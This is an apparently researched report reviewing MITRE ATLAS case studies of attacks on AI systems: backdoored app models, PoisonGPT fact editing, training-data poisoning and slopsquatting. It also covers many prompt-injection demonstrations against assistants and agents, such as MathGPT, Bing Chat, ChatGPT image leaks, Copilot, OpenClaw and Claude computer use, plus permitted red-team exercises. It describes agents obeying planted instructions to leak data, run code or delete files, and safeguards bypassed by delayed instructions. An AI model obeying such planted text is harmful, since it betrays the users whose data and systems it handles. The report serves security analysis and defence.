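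Li and colleagues then collected 43,507 Android apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model in one of two common formats. They unpacked each app, added the backdoor and repackaged it. Of the altered apps, 54 ran without crashing, and these are the ones MITRE calls vulnerable. One was a payment app with more than 100 million downloads, and 21 had more than 100,000. Several others were demonstration apps that few people used.

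Of the 62 failures, 34 were due to apps that resisted repackaging, for example by checking the developer's signature at startup. Most of the rest came from limits of the team's tool, which could not read some model files or handle models for sound and text.

The paper demonstrates the backdoor in three apps. A traffic sign app read a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping". A face authentication app identified a person holding a handwritten sign as somebody else, and an app that reads banknotes aloud for blind people mistook 20 euros for 500 Hungarian forints.

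The researchers did all of this on their own copies and assumed that an attacker could get an altered app onto a victim's phone. Android will not install an app as an update if its signature differs from the original's, so the attacker would have to persuade people to download it from somewhere else. Li and colleagues suggested but did not test other routes, such as replacing a model while an app downloads it, or using a second malicious app to alter a model in shared storage.

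Someone who can replace an app could also put ordinary malware in it, but a backdoor in the model is harder to notice. The team uploaded the altered apps to VirusTotal, and no antivirus engine reported a problem, since the apps' code had not changed. The team informed the developers and recommended encrypting model files and checking their signatures whenever the app runs. The paper does not report how many developers followed this advice.

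### PoisonGPT and the missing letter

In July 2023 researchers at the company Mithril Security tested a way of distributing a tampered model. They changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, it answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally.

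Mithril Security's *PoisonGPT* used an editing method called ROME, which treats a layer inside the model as a lookup table. In this table, an internal code for a subject, such as the first Moon landing, retrieves what the model has learned about that subject. Without further training, ROME makes a small change to the layer's weights, W′ = W + uvᵀ. ROME chooses the list of numbers v to respond to the code for that subject and hardly at all to others, and the list u supplies the new content.

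Mithril's main argument was that a model with one false fact would pass safety checks, even if a hub such as Hugging Face tested every upload on a standard set of questions. If one question in a 10,000-question test were about the Moon landing, a wrong answer would lower the score by a hundredth of a percentage point. The same would apply to a subtle edit about a medicine or a politician.

Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public site, under a misleading name. MITRE writes that users "could have downloaded" the model and spread its falsehoods, but names nobody who did. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the case does not show whether the site would have found it on its own. Mithril directed testers to a copy under its own name, and Hugging Face has since listed a model called gpt-j-6B there.

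A scanner can look for the malicious code that real attackers have hidden in models on Hugging Face, but it can't pick out a false statement stored in a model's weights, because the numbers that encode it look like any others.

### Expired domains behind training data

Many large image collections for training AI are lists of web addresses, each with a description of the picture there. Anyone who wants to train a model has to download the pictures, perhaps years after the list was compiled. By then, some of the websites have closed and their domain names are for sale.

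*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack on datasets distributed as lists of image addresses and descriptions. The attacker buys an expired domain and puts new pictures at the old addresses. The descriptions in the list stay the same, so if a speed limit sign replaces a stop sign, the model learns to connect the speed limit sign with the words "stop sign". The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who later downloads the pictures see different things at the same address.

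According to MITRE's summary, enough of the domains were for sale to carry out the attack for 10 popular datasets. This does not show that any model in public use has learned from poisoned pictures, and the paper describes the effect on later models as potential.

The researchers also checked whether anyone was already doing this and concluded that nobody was. Few of the Exercises include such a check. It applies to early 2023 and might have missed a buyer who replaced only a few pictures. MITRE dates the case to 6 June 2024, 16 months after the paper first appeared, so the ATLAS date makes the check look more recent than it is.

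The problem grows as a dataset ages, because more of its domains expire. The people who compile the dataset could store a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so that anyone who downloads it can reject pictures that no longer match. But many websites resize or recompress their images for harmless reasons, and a strict check would reject those too.

### Models in unlocked registries

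Companies often package software in containers, which hold a program and everything it needs to run. They store the containers in a registry, and their servers download them from there. If a company leaves its registry open to the internet, strangers may be able to read the containers, and if the registry also accepts uploads, they can replace them.

Oliveira and Fiser, of the security company Trend Micro, searched for such registries. In *Silent Sabotage*, they report finding more than 8,000, of which 70 percent had overly permissive access controls, such as permission to upload. The registries contained 1,453 AI models. Almost half were in ONNX, a format that stores a model as a graph of mathematical operations. DeepPayload attaches its detector and switch to this kind of graph, so a writable registry could provide the delivery route that Li and colleagues had to assume.

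The registries were live systems that belonged to other people, but Oliveira and Fiser only simulated the tampering and did not report finding an altered model in anyone's registry. For a real attack to work, the company would also have to fetch the altered bundle and run it without checking where it came from. The published figures do not show how many of the 1,453 models were in registries that allowed uploads, or how many were in use, and some may have been old experiments.

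MITRE dates the case to 26 September 2023, but the figures must be later, because Trend Micro describes the 8,000 registries as double the number observed in 2023. The increase suggests that the problem was growing, although a more thorough search would also raise the count. In July 2025, Trend Micro (2025) warned of thousands of exposed AI servers and of the risk of theft, poisoning and ransom. The company sells protection against such attacks, but the owner of an open registry can fix it for free by requiring a password and restricting uploads.

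### Packages that chatbots invent

Programmers build software from packages, which they install by name from public collections such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a programmer asks a chatbot for code, the answer may include a package that does not exist. An attacker who learns that a chatbot often invents a certain name can register a package under that name and fill it with malware, which is then installed by the next programmer who follows the chatbot's advice.

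ATLAS credits this case to the security companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security and dates it to June 2024. The companies found that ChatGPT and similar models invent names of software packages. MITRE says an attacker could publish a malicious package under such a name, so the case shows that an attack is possible. The case's references include an incident report, which MITRE's summary does not discuss, about developers downloading invented packages thousands of times.

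Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name slopsquatting for this idea, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It resembles an older trick, in which attackers register misspellings of popular packages and wait for typing errors. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers no longer have to guess, because they can put many questions to popular models and register the package names that keep coming up.

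How often this attack could work depends on how often models invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) cites an earlier study of 576,000 code samples from 16 models, in which 5.2 percent of package references from commercial models and 21.7 percent from open models were invented. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. This gives an attacker many names to choose from, but most of them may never come up again.

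*The Range Shrinks* then tested five newer models and found that all five invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Better models have therefore not removed the opportunity for attackers. The shared names are the most useful to an attacker, because registering one could reach users of several companies' chatbots.

Such counts are easy to get wrong. The name a programmer writes in code often differs from the package's registered name. For example, code that uses the image library Pillow calls it PIL. The first three versions of *The Range Shrinks* counted such names as package names. They also checked names against lists from 2025, which were already out of date.

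*PackMonitor* proposes monitoring a model while it writes to prevent it from inventing package names. The simplest form of that idea would allow only the names of existing packages, but this would not help once an attacker had registered an invented name, because the package would then exist.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found evidence that this gap matters. They gave 300 programming requests to models that run on a user's own computer, and 76 percent of the runs contained no invented package. Half of the inventions their detector flagged were already registered on PyPI, under names such as "pil" and "faiss", as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These had passed a check for whether the package exists, and a second program caught them from features of the name and its PyPI entry. They may not be malicious, since a hobbyist may have registered a short name years ago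 and abandoned it. Somebody would have to examine their code to find out whether any of them belongs to an attacker.

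## Researchers who took over assistants and agents with planted text

In more than two dozen ATLAS Exercises, researchers gave an AI system text that it followed as an instruction. The researchers ran code on a website's server, extracted private conversations and emails, and took control of agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on a user's behalf. The AI system took the harmful step itself in these Exercises, whereas a programmer takes that step when installing a package that a chatbot invented.

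### How outside text becomes an action

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and any outside material, such as a web page, as one text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts priority, but the markers are also text, and the training only makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions. A database program, by contrast, can keep commands and data in separate channels, so it does not run a customer's surname that looks like a command.

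In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity wrote an email containing the labels that Microsoft 365 Copilot placed around passages from retrieved documents. They had learned the labels by questioning Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's work emails and documents. According to MITRE, the labels made the email's text look to the model like a snippet of a real document.

The email reached the model through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An assistant with RAG finds stored documents that match the user's question and adds them to the text the model reads. Copilot added every incoming email to its document store, even if the recipient never opened it, so an attacker needed only the recipient's email address and a good guess at what they would ask Copilot.

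A model produces only text, but when it writes a request in an agreed format, the program around it searches a mailbox, sends a message or runs a command, usually with the user's permissions. JFrog, a software security company, considers the risk of prompt injection much lower when the model isn't connected to a system that can act.

### MathGPT and the code its model wrote

Early language models were poor at exact arithmetic but better at writing programs to do it. MathGPT, a public website, therefore passed each visitor's question to the language model GPT-3, ran the Python code that GPT-3 wrote, and displayed the code and the answer. A visitor who could steer GPT-3's response could choose what code the server ran, which on an ordinary website is the developer's decision.

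In January 2023, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp attacked MathGPT, a site that used GPT-3. The site's answers made him suspect that it ran the code GPT-3 wrote. He told the model to ignore its task and print a greeting, and it wrote code that printed one. He then asked for code that would display the server's environment variables, which are settings that programs on a computer can read. They included MathGPT's secret key for GPT-3. Finally, he asked for a computation that would never end, and the site stopped responding until its server restarted.

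Stumpp could have used the key to spend MathGPT's money, but MITRE does not report that he did. The outage did affect a live service. After he reported the flaw, the operators replaced the key and blocked certain prompts.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* that blocking prompts is a weak defense, because differently worded requests can produce the same program. The attack could also have done more damage. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, describes a similar hypothetical math application in which an attacker makes the model write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

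### LLMSmith: 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks

Many developers build such applications on frameworks, collections of ready-made code that handle the exchange with the model. A flaw in a framework can affect every application that uses the faulty part. Liu and colleagues built a tool called LLMSmith to look for remote code execution (RCE) flaws, which let an outsider run code on someone else's computer.

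LLMSmith traces function calls in a framework's source code to find paths from a function that application developers use to one that executes code. It found 51 such paths in about 20 seconds, with a false positive rate of 13.7 percent. The team then tested on its own machines whether the paths were exploitable.

The team reported 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, including the widely used LangChain and LlamaIndex. MITRE describes all 20 as remote code execution, but the paper puts only 19 in that category; the other let an attacker read and write arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. Thirteen received CVE numbers, and six of those had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

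The team then looked for public applications that might have inherited the flaws. It searched code-sharing sites for projects that used the vulnerable functions, then searched app markets with keywords from those projects' descriptions. It found 51 applications and successfully attacked 17. Sixteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker manipulates the commands sent to a database.

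The team had chosen applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so its high success rate, one in three, does not apply to AI applications in general. Tests could fail because of filters, server restrictions or the randomness of the model's answers. A model can make up the output of a program that never ran, so the team had to test for hallucination before concluding that an application executed code.

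The researchers reported the flaws to the developers. To avoid disrupting the public services, they used local copies to try the more damaging follow-up attacks, such as leaking users' data and taking full control of a server.

Liu and colleagues doubted that the usual remedy of running generated code in a sandbox would suit these frameworks, because sandboxes are bulky and strict limits can break useful features. MITRE still recommends sandboxes for agents, with limited network access and a clean starting point for each run. Losing some features may be acceptable if it keeps strangers from running code on the server.

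Newer frameworks have had the same problem. In May 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described a flaw in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents. Its search function could execute a filter containing words from the user's message, so one prompt could run code on the host computer. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in systems that use language models and in the software around them.

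### Bing Chat as a pirate

Stumpp and the LLMSmith team typed their own prompts, but in 2023 Kai Greshake of Saarland University showed that an attacker could leave instructions on a web page for somebody else's assistant to read. With the user's permission, Microsoft's Bing Chat could see the websites open in the browser. Greshake's page hid instructions from visitors in size-zero text that Bing Chat could still read.

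The instructions told Bing Chat to talk like a pirate, coax the user into giving personal information such as a name, and encourage the user to click a link. The link's web address contained that information, so clicking would send it to the attacker.

MITRE writes that the user only had to chat with Bing while the page was open. That was enough to change Bing Chat's behavior, but the theft also required the user to reveal something personal and click the link. MITRE also calls the change silent, although most users would notice an assistant talking like a pirate. Greshake probably chose the pirate to make the takeover obvious in a demonstration, and a criminal would leave it out.

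Attackers can also split their instructions into separate prompts. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on indirect prompt injection, placed a first prompt in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. That prompt led a test search application built on GPT-4 to search for a particular term, which brought up a second prompt. The page the victim visits then needs to hide only the first prompt.

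### How a picture leaked ChatGPT conversations

In May 2023 the security blog Embrace the Red demonstrated a leak that required no click. ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which can also tell the user's browser to load a picture from a given web address. The attack used this feature in four steps:

1. The attacker puts a prompt on a public web page.
2. The user asks ChatGPT something that makes it fetch the page with WebPilot, an add-on for reading websites.
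3. The prompt makes ChatGPT include a picture in its answer, with the user's conversation written into the picture's web address.
4. ChatGPT's interface tries to display the picture and so sends the address, with the conversation in it, to the attacker's server.

The researcher also showed that the page could make ChatGPT use an add-on for the travel site Expedia, which the user hadn't asked for.

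One defense is to load pictures only from approved websites. Google's chatbot Bard had such a rule, but it allowed Google's own addresses, and anyone can host a small program on one of those. In November 2023 Embrace the Red planted the prompt in a shared Google document and used such a program to collect a Bard user's conversation. Google fixed the vulnerability without changing the rule or stopping Bard from showing pictures, so MITRE suspects that Google now filters the data in the addresses.

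OpenAI later prevented ChatGPT from building web addresses that could carry data. In September 2025 researchers at the security company Radware got around this by giving it a list of ready-made addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT then opened the addresses that spelled out the stolen information.

### The skill that 16 people ran

OpenClaw, first called ClawdBot, is a free personal assistant that people install on their own devices. Its features include clearing an inbox, sending emails, managing a calendar and checking in for flights (MITRE, 2026). Users can install skills, which are add-ons for particular tasks, from a public registry called ClawdHub.

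In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill for an AI assistant with a prompt injection that made the assistant run a command contacting his server. He used the access only to warn users, but he could have installed malware. In the first eight hours, 16 users downloaded and ran the skill.

These were apparently real users who had not agreed to take part, which makes this one of the most realistic tests in ATLAS. They chose the skill themselves, so O'Reilly did not have to guess what they would ask or persuade them to open an email. But he says he made the skill look popular by using a flaw in ClawdHub to push its download count above 4,000, the highest in the registry. There were only 16 users, and some may have been other researchers examining a new registry. MITRE does not report whether the assistants asked for permission before running the command.

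A day earlier, O'Reilly had reported finding hundreds of ClawdBot control panels exposed to the internet, some without a login. Through them he could read keys and passwords for other services. He could also give the assistants orders in the chat window as if he were the owner, so he did not need to hide any text. In at least one case, this access gave him full control of the container the assistant ran in.

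### The remaining demonstrations

The table summarizes 23 further cases from MITRE's data, including the exposed control panels and the Radware and Semantic Kernel cases. Several involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Cursor is a code editor with an AI assistant, and Claude computer use lets Anthropic's model operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

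| Target | Entry point | User action required | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Email | Ask for a supplier's bank details | Copilot gives the attacker's account, with a citation | Microsoft said it was investigating |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), 2025 | Email | None with the email itself | Company data sent to the attacker | Fixed |
| Customer service agent in Copilot Studio, 2025 | Email to the agent's inbox | None | Customer records emailed out | Fixed, though other prompts may work |
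| Slack AI, 2024 | Post in a public channel | Ask a related question, click a link | Secret from a private channel leaks | None recorded |
| Jira Service Management, 2025 | Outsider's support ticket | Employee handles the ticket with an agent | Agent acts with the employee's access | None recorded |
| ChatGPT memory, 2024 | Shared Google document | Refer to the document | False facts persist in later chats | None recorded |
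| ChatGPT (ZombieAgent), 2025 | Email | Ask for help with the inbox | Data leaks, and the prompt can spread to contacts | None recorded |
| Gemini, 2024 | Outside content | Send another message | Gemini uses tools it should have withheld | None recorded |
| Gemini, 2025 | Calendar invitation | Ask about events, then reply | Deleted events, leaked mail, control of home devices | None recorded |
| Lenovo's support chatbot, 2025 | Message to the chatbot | Support employee opens the chat | Employee's login cookie leaks | Lenovo said it had corrected the issue |
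| Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot desktop apps, 2025 | Login tokens in the computer's memory | None, but the attack is local | Access to conversations | Reports closed without a fix |
| Email assistant (Morris II), 2024 | Email | None | Replies leak data and carry the prompt onward | None recorded |
| Cursor and GitHub Copilot, 2025 | Hidden characters in a shared settings file | Use the file | Backdoors in generated code | GitHub added a warning, Cursor held users responsible |
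| Cursor, 2025 | Web page read through an MCP tool | Request the page, approve a command | Files with credentials leak | None recorded |
| Agents using MCP, 2025 | Description of a malicious tool | Connect and use the tool | Files with credentials leak | None recorded |
| Claude Code GitHub Action, 2026 | Text in a code project | None once set up | Secret key leaks | Mitigated in six days |
| Semantic Kernel, 2026 | Message to an agent | None | Code runs on the host | Fixed |
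| Claude computer use, 2024 | PDF | Ask Claude to use the file | Command to delete the file system | None recorded |
| Claude computer use, 2025 | Website | Ask Claude to visit | Claude downloads and runs a script | None recorded |
| OpenClaw, January 2026 | Exposed control panel | None | Credentials, control of the assistant | None recorded |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Malicious link | Click | Commands run on the computer | CVE number assigned |
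| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Web page | Let the agent read the page | Lasting remote control | None recorded |
| Models in GGUF, a common file format, 2025 | Altered template in the model file | Run the model | Changed answers, leaked data, malicious code | None recorded |

Some of the attacks gained access without prompt injection. The attack on the desktop apps began with stolen login tokens, and the OpenClaw link exploited a flaw in the web connection.

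### How realistic were the demonstrations?

MITRE rarely states who controlled the victim's account. Where it gives details, the researchers often controlled both the attack and its target. Zenity built the customer service agent it attacked, modeling it on one made by the consulting firm McKinsey, and Microsoft tested Claude Code in a laboratory. Such tests can show that an attack works, but the researchers can make sure that the victim opens the right page or asks the right question.

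The attack with false bank details would succeed only if the victim asked about that particular supplier, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email, and the victim sent the money without checking the account elsewhere. Zenity developed its prompts by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot. MITRE divides the attack into 14 steps, and the last one, the loss of money, is hypothetical.

In the Lenovo test, the researchers asked for a human support agent. The agent's browser loaded the conversation and sent a login cookie to the researchers' server. According to MITRE, an attacker could then have tried to use the cookie to read other customers' conversations.

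A confirmation prompt can stop an attack if the user reads it. Cursor asked for confirmation before running the command that would have sent out the credentials, and MITRE notes that this might have prevented the theft. But users who approve many harmless commands may stop reading the prompts, and attackers can sometimes turn the prompts off, as the malicious OpenClaw link did by changing the assistant's settings.

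Attackers got past other safeguards by delaying their instructions or giving a false explanation. Gemini was not supposed to use tools that reach sensitive data in the same turn that it read untrusted content. In February 2024 Embrace the Red got around this by planting an instruction that took effect in the next turn. In the calendar attack of August 2025, the planted instructions also took effect after a later message, even one as simple as "Thanks". The PDF aimed at Claude described the computer as a safe environment for testing dangerous commands, and Claude ran the command to delete everything.

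MITRE records no vendor response for 14 of the 23 cases in the table, but the flaws may have been fixed. MITRE's entry on the 2023 picture leak also lists no response from OpenAI, although OpenAI had restricted such web addresses by the time of Radware's test.

Some fixes can permanently block one method of attack, however the prompt is worded. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from reading the system files that exposed the key, and Microsoft repaired the search function in Semantic Kernel. But if a company only blocks a known prompt, attackers can reword it, as MITRE warns in the Copilot Studio case. MITRE therefore advises companies to check an agent's inputs and outputs with software outside the agent, which an injected prompt can't override.

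### Have real attackers used planted text?

In release 2026.07, no Incident describes an outsider who stole data or money by planting text for someone's assistant to read. The two closest cases both failed. The Skynet malware's message to AI tools did not work in tests, and an intruder added instructions to delete files to Amazon's Q coding assistant, but a syntax error kept the instructions from running. In a third case, a fake connector between AI agents and the email service Postmark stole real users' emails, but with ordinary code. MITRE writes that there is no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak.

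However, OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reports two cases as the work of attackers. In its list of exploits from the second quarter of 2025, attackers used prompt injection to extract ChatGPT users' data in March, and hid malicious instructions in tool descriptions for GPT-4.1 from April. OWASP names no victim in either case, and its list mixes documented exploits with research. The GPT-4.1 entry closely resembles a demonstration that the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025, so it may describe the technique rather than a separate crime.

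The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Someone whose conversation leaks through an image may see only an ordinary answer, and an EchoLeak victim would not have had to open the email. The traces would mostly be in the logs of the AI company or the victim's employer, and neither would necessarily recognize an unusual web address as a sign of theft. O'Reilly could count 16 users because his own server received their requests, but a criminal who published such a skill would have no reason to report the number.

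## Red-team exercises carried out with permission

Some attackers in the ATLAS case studies worked for the owner of the system they attacked, or for a company that tests such systems. In 2020 Microsoft's AI red team disrupted one of the company's cloud services, and MITRE's red team fooled a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern. In 2024 a team at iProov used a face swap to pass an identity check on a phone.

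The owner's consent is clear only in the first case, because Microsoft owned the target. MITRE does not name the services in the other two or say whether their operators knew about the tests.

### Eight steps into an Azure service

The red team wanted to disrupt an internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Its attack had eight steps.

| Step | What the team did | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
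| S00 | Gathered information about the target model | Concerns the model |
| S01 | Entered the network with a valid account | Ordinary intrusion |
| S02 | Found the model file and the training data | Ordinary search, for AI files |
| S03 | Copied both out of the network | Ordinary intrusion |
| S04 | Crafted misleading inputs offline, using the stolen model and data | Concerns the model |
| S05 | Reached the live model through an exposed interface | Ordinary access, to a model |
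| S06 | Sent the inputs to the live model to check that they worked | Concerns the model |
| S07 | Replayed the inputs and achieved its goals | Concerns the model |

Stealing the model partway through made the rest of the attack much easier because the team no longer needed a proxy model, just as Skylight did not need one for Cylance. The team prepared the inputs on the stolen copy before sending them to the live service, so a limit on the number of requests would probably not have stopped the attack.

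MITRE does not explain what the service did, so it is unclear how a wrong answer from a model could disrupt it. A February 2021 talk by Hyrum Anderson, an architect in Microsoft's machine learning security group, suggests one way. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021), he described an exercise against a model that decided which physical server should run each program or virtual machine that a user requested.

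Cloud operators often promise more capacity than a server has, because customers rarely use their full share at the same time. For example, a server with 64 processor cores might host virtual machines with 90 cores in total. An attacker who knows which requests will make the model overfill a server can submit them and then run all the resulting machines at full load. Other users' programs there slow down or stop. Anderson's team worked out such requests offline, on its own version of the model, because the team did not know what monitoring the real one had.

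Dark Reading reports that the team then logged in through a different account and set up the machines. Anderson said the team "could then" cause the outage, so it is unclear whether any real user was affected.

### Did Anderson describe the same exercise?

In both accounts, a Microsoft team started with valid credentials, prepared the attack offline and aimed to disrupt an internal service. In the ATLAS account, the team stole the model file. In Anderson's talk, the team never had the file, but it found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the data collection code, and used them to build what he called a "poor man's" replica.

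In *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), an interview on the podcast Security Unlocked, Anderson also mentioned an early exercise in which he accompanied the Azure red team as its machine learning expert. The others found the model, he broke it, and they completed the operation. He said that parts of the exercise were public. He had joined Microsoft about a year and a half before the interview, which fits both the 2020 Azure case and the Edge AI case from February 2020, so the interview doesn't show which one he meant.

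Anderson's talk and the ATLAS record may describe the same exercise, but their accounts differ in a way that matters to defenders. Encrypting the model file would have stopped the attack described in ATLAS, but not the one described in the talk, which required only permission to read the training data.

The main lesson is the conventional one that access control matters most. Anderson (2021) wrote in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that access control and permissions remain the most important protection for machine learning systems. They are also easier to fix than a model. A company can close an account or restrict a folder in minutes, but in the podcast Anderson called patching a model "a really gnarly issue". He also recommended simple checks on a model's decisions, such as whether it is giving out too many resources. Such a check could stop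 this attack even if the model kept making the same mistake.

### A printed patch that fooled face identification

MITRE's team attacked a service that compares a face with a list of known people and names the best match. The team wanted a targeted misclassification, meaning the service would give one particular wrong name. This is harder than causing just any wrong answer, but more useful to an impostor.

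MITRE describes ten steps in the exercise. After initial research, the team sent requests to the service from a valid account and used the responses to work out which identities it could recognize. An attacker needs this list to choose whom to impersonate. The team then collected representative public data, trained a proxy model on it and used the proxy to design a visual pattern. When it printed the pattern and placed it in front of the camera, the service made the misidentification the team wanted.

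A printed pattern is harder to design than a digital one. The Azure Edge team could give a model the exact pixels they had computed, but a printer changes a pattern's colors, and the way it looks on camera depends on the angle, distance and light. A pattern that works in one photograph may fail if the person turns slightly.

The team dealt with this through a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates many viewing conditions and looks for the pattern p that gives the highest average score across all of them:

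average score = [S(t₁(p)) + S(t₂(p)) + … + S(tₙ(p))] / n

Here t₁(p) is the scene with the pattern under the first simulated condition, such as dim light or a tilted head, and S is the proxy's confidence that the scene shows the target person. Suppose one pattern scores 0.9 from the front and 0.1 from each side, and another scores 0.6 from all three directions. The first scores higher if the attacker tests only the front view, but over all three views it averages about 0.37, against 0.6 for the second, so the method selects the second.

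A patch usually doesn't have to be invisible, unlike the altered image in the Edge AI case. The attacker limits the patch's area but not how strongly it changes the picture. Because people can notice a visible patch, the attack is most useful where nobody is watching, such as at an unattended door. MITRE writes only that the team put the patch "in the physical environment", so it is unclear whether somebody wore it, held it or stuck it to a wall.

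The attack also had to transfer from the proxy to the real service, which only a minority of the Berkeley team's translation errors did. The patch also had to keep working after it was printed and captured by a camera. The red team succeeded, but MITRE does not say how many attempts the team made or how many people and viewing conditions it tested. A patch that worked once from one spot would be much less worrying than one that worked on most people who walked past.

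Protecting the path between the camera and the server would help against the tax fraudsters but not against this attack, because the camera sent a genuine picture of a misleading scene.

### iProov's face swap and the Shanghai tax fraud

iProov's team followed nearly the same route as the fraudsters in Shanghai. The biggest changes were in the video and the phone.

| | Shanghai tax fraud | iProov's exercise |
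|---|---|---|
| Source material | Identity data and face photographs from a black market | Identity data and face photographs from social networks or black-market sites |
| Video | Still photographs animated in advance | Victim's face placed on live video |
| Phone | Customized phone with altered Android | Ordinary phone with unaltered Android |
| Way in | Virtual camera app | Virtual camera app |
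| System | Tax office's live service | Financial app in a test environment |
| Afterwards | False invoices | Nothing, though MITRE lists financial harm as possible |

A live face swap copies the movements of the person in front of the attacker's camera. If the app asks the user to turn left and then blink, the attacker does so, and the victim's face makes the same movements. Prepared clips can't follow such instructions as easily.

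Many apps check whether someone has tampered with the phone's operating system, and such a check might have caught the fraudsters' custom version of Android. iProov (2025) reported that its virtual camera app worked on phones with unmodified operating systems, which would pass this check.

Reports differ on whose identity was used in the test. MITRE writes that the researchers logged in under a victim's identity, while iProov writes that its head of red teaming did so under a fictitious one. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) also reports a fictitious identity and describes a simulated sign-up session. A fictitious identity is enough to open a new account but not to take over an existing one, so the test may not have covered takeovers.

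The steps MITRE lists also don't involve an identity document. A criminal opening a bank account would usually need a forged one too, which ProKYC can produce.

### A seller of defenses tests an identity check

iProov sells face verification and has an interest in showing that other products fail. Its announcement advised organizations to choose vendors that had passed tests against CEN 18099, a European standard for resisting injected video. That may be good advice, but it is also marketing.

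MITRE reports that the attack beat both active liveness checks, which ask the user to make movements, and passive ones, which look for signs of life without asking for anything. iProov argued that the exercise showed why active checks are "particularly vulnerable", but the result doesn't show that they are more vulnerable than passive ones, because neither iProov nor MITRE published success rates for either kind. They also did not name the service, which could have been one of the weakest on the market.

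iProov called the ATLAS listing "independent, third-party validation". However, MITRE does not report that it repeated the test, and its case study cites no outside report. Publication shows that MITRE considered the account suitable for ATLAS, which is weaker than confirming the result.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) provides better independent evidence. It examined 17 face-swapping tools and 8 camera injection tools that researchers collected from criminal forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the face-swapping tools worked in real time, and three of those could feed their output into a virtual camera. Three of the injection tools accepted both live and recorded video, and another three accepted only material prepared in advance.

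The World Economic Forum concluded that most injection tools seemed limited against identity checks that vary their requests and examine the integrity of the app. This is consistent with iProov's result, because an attacker needs only one combination that works, but it suggests that a criminal who picks a tool at random would often fail. The findings on face swapping come from the tools' own documentation and websites, not from tests, so the tools could perform better or worse in practice. The paper's tests also did not cover every commercial identity check.

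### What permission does to the evidence

A red team with permission may start with access that an outsider would first have to gain. According to Dark Reading, Anderson's team assumed that attackers could get credentials by phishing or because employees reuse passwords. The assumption is sensible, since criminals in one ATLAS Incident used stolen credentials to reach language models on cloud services. But it lets the team skip the stage at which many attacks would fail, so the exercise can't show how often an outsider would get that far.

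The objection is much weaker for the other two exercises, because a customer could get an account with a commercial face identification service in the normal way, and anyone can start to sign up for a financial app. The main problem with these two exercises is the missing numbers.

Outsiders can't check the results, because MITRE lists no references for any of the three exercises. The only public description of the Azure team's eight steps is a few sentences long. In the face identification case, MITRE both carried out the attack and published the case study.

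A single successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that a system is safe. If the account is accurate, the Azure exercise disproves the assumption that a model is secure because outsiders can't send it requests, which Anderson called "security by obscurity". The Azure team also had to find the model on a network, whereas many academic studies begin with an attacker who already has it.

The owner of the tested system can learn more from the exercise than the public can. Microsoft could compare the team's notes with its own logs to see which steps, if any, set off an alarm. It could also find out whether a single change, such as restricting access to the training data, would have stopped the attack.

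These exercises do not show that criminals were doing the same. In the podcast, Anderson distinguished a risk, a weakness that somebody could exploit, from a threat, somebody exploiting it, and said that red teams deal with the risk. In 2021 he had not seen attackers widely use the algorithmic methods that researchers use, probably because simple guessing was easier, and he expected this to change if defenders made guessing harder.

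In July 2026 MITRE added AI red teams to its catalog of defenses. It advises teams to define the imagined attacker's access and knowledge in advance, document failed attacks as well as successful ones, and test the system again after repairs. The three case studies here report no failed attempts and no second test, so readers can't tell how reliable the attacks were or whether they would still work.

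## How many cases involved real adversaries

Few of the attackers in the MITRE ATLAS case studies were criminals, though many of the systems were real. Release 2026.07 contains 68 cases, of which MITRE labels 18 as Incidents and 50 as Exercises. In at least one of the Incidents, the intruders were researchers. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry on a training site for security analysts, nonetheless calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals".

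| Year of event | Incidents | Exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2020 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2021 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2024 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 2025 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| 2026 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | **18** | **50** | **68** |

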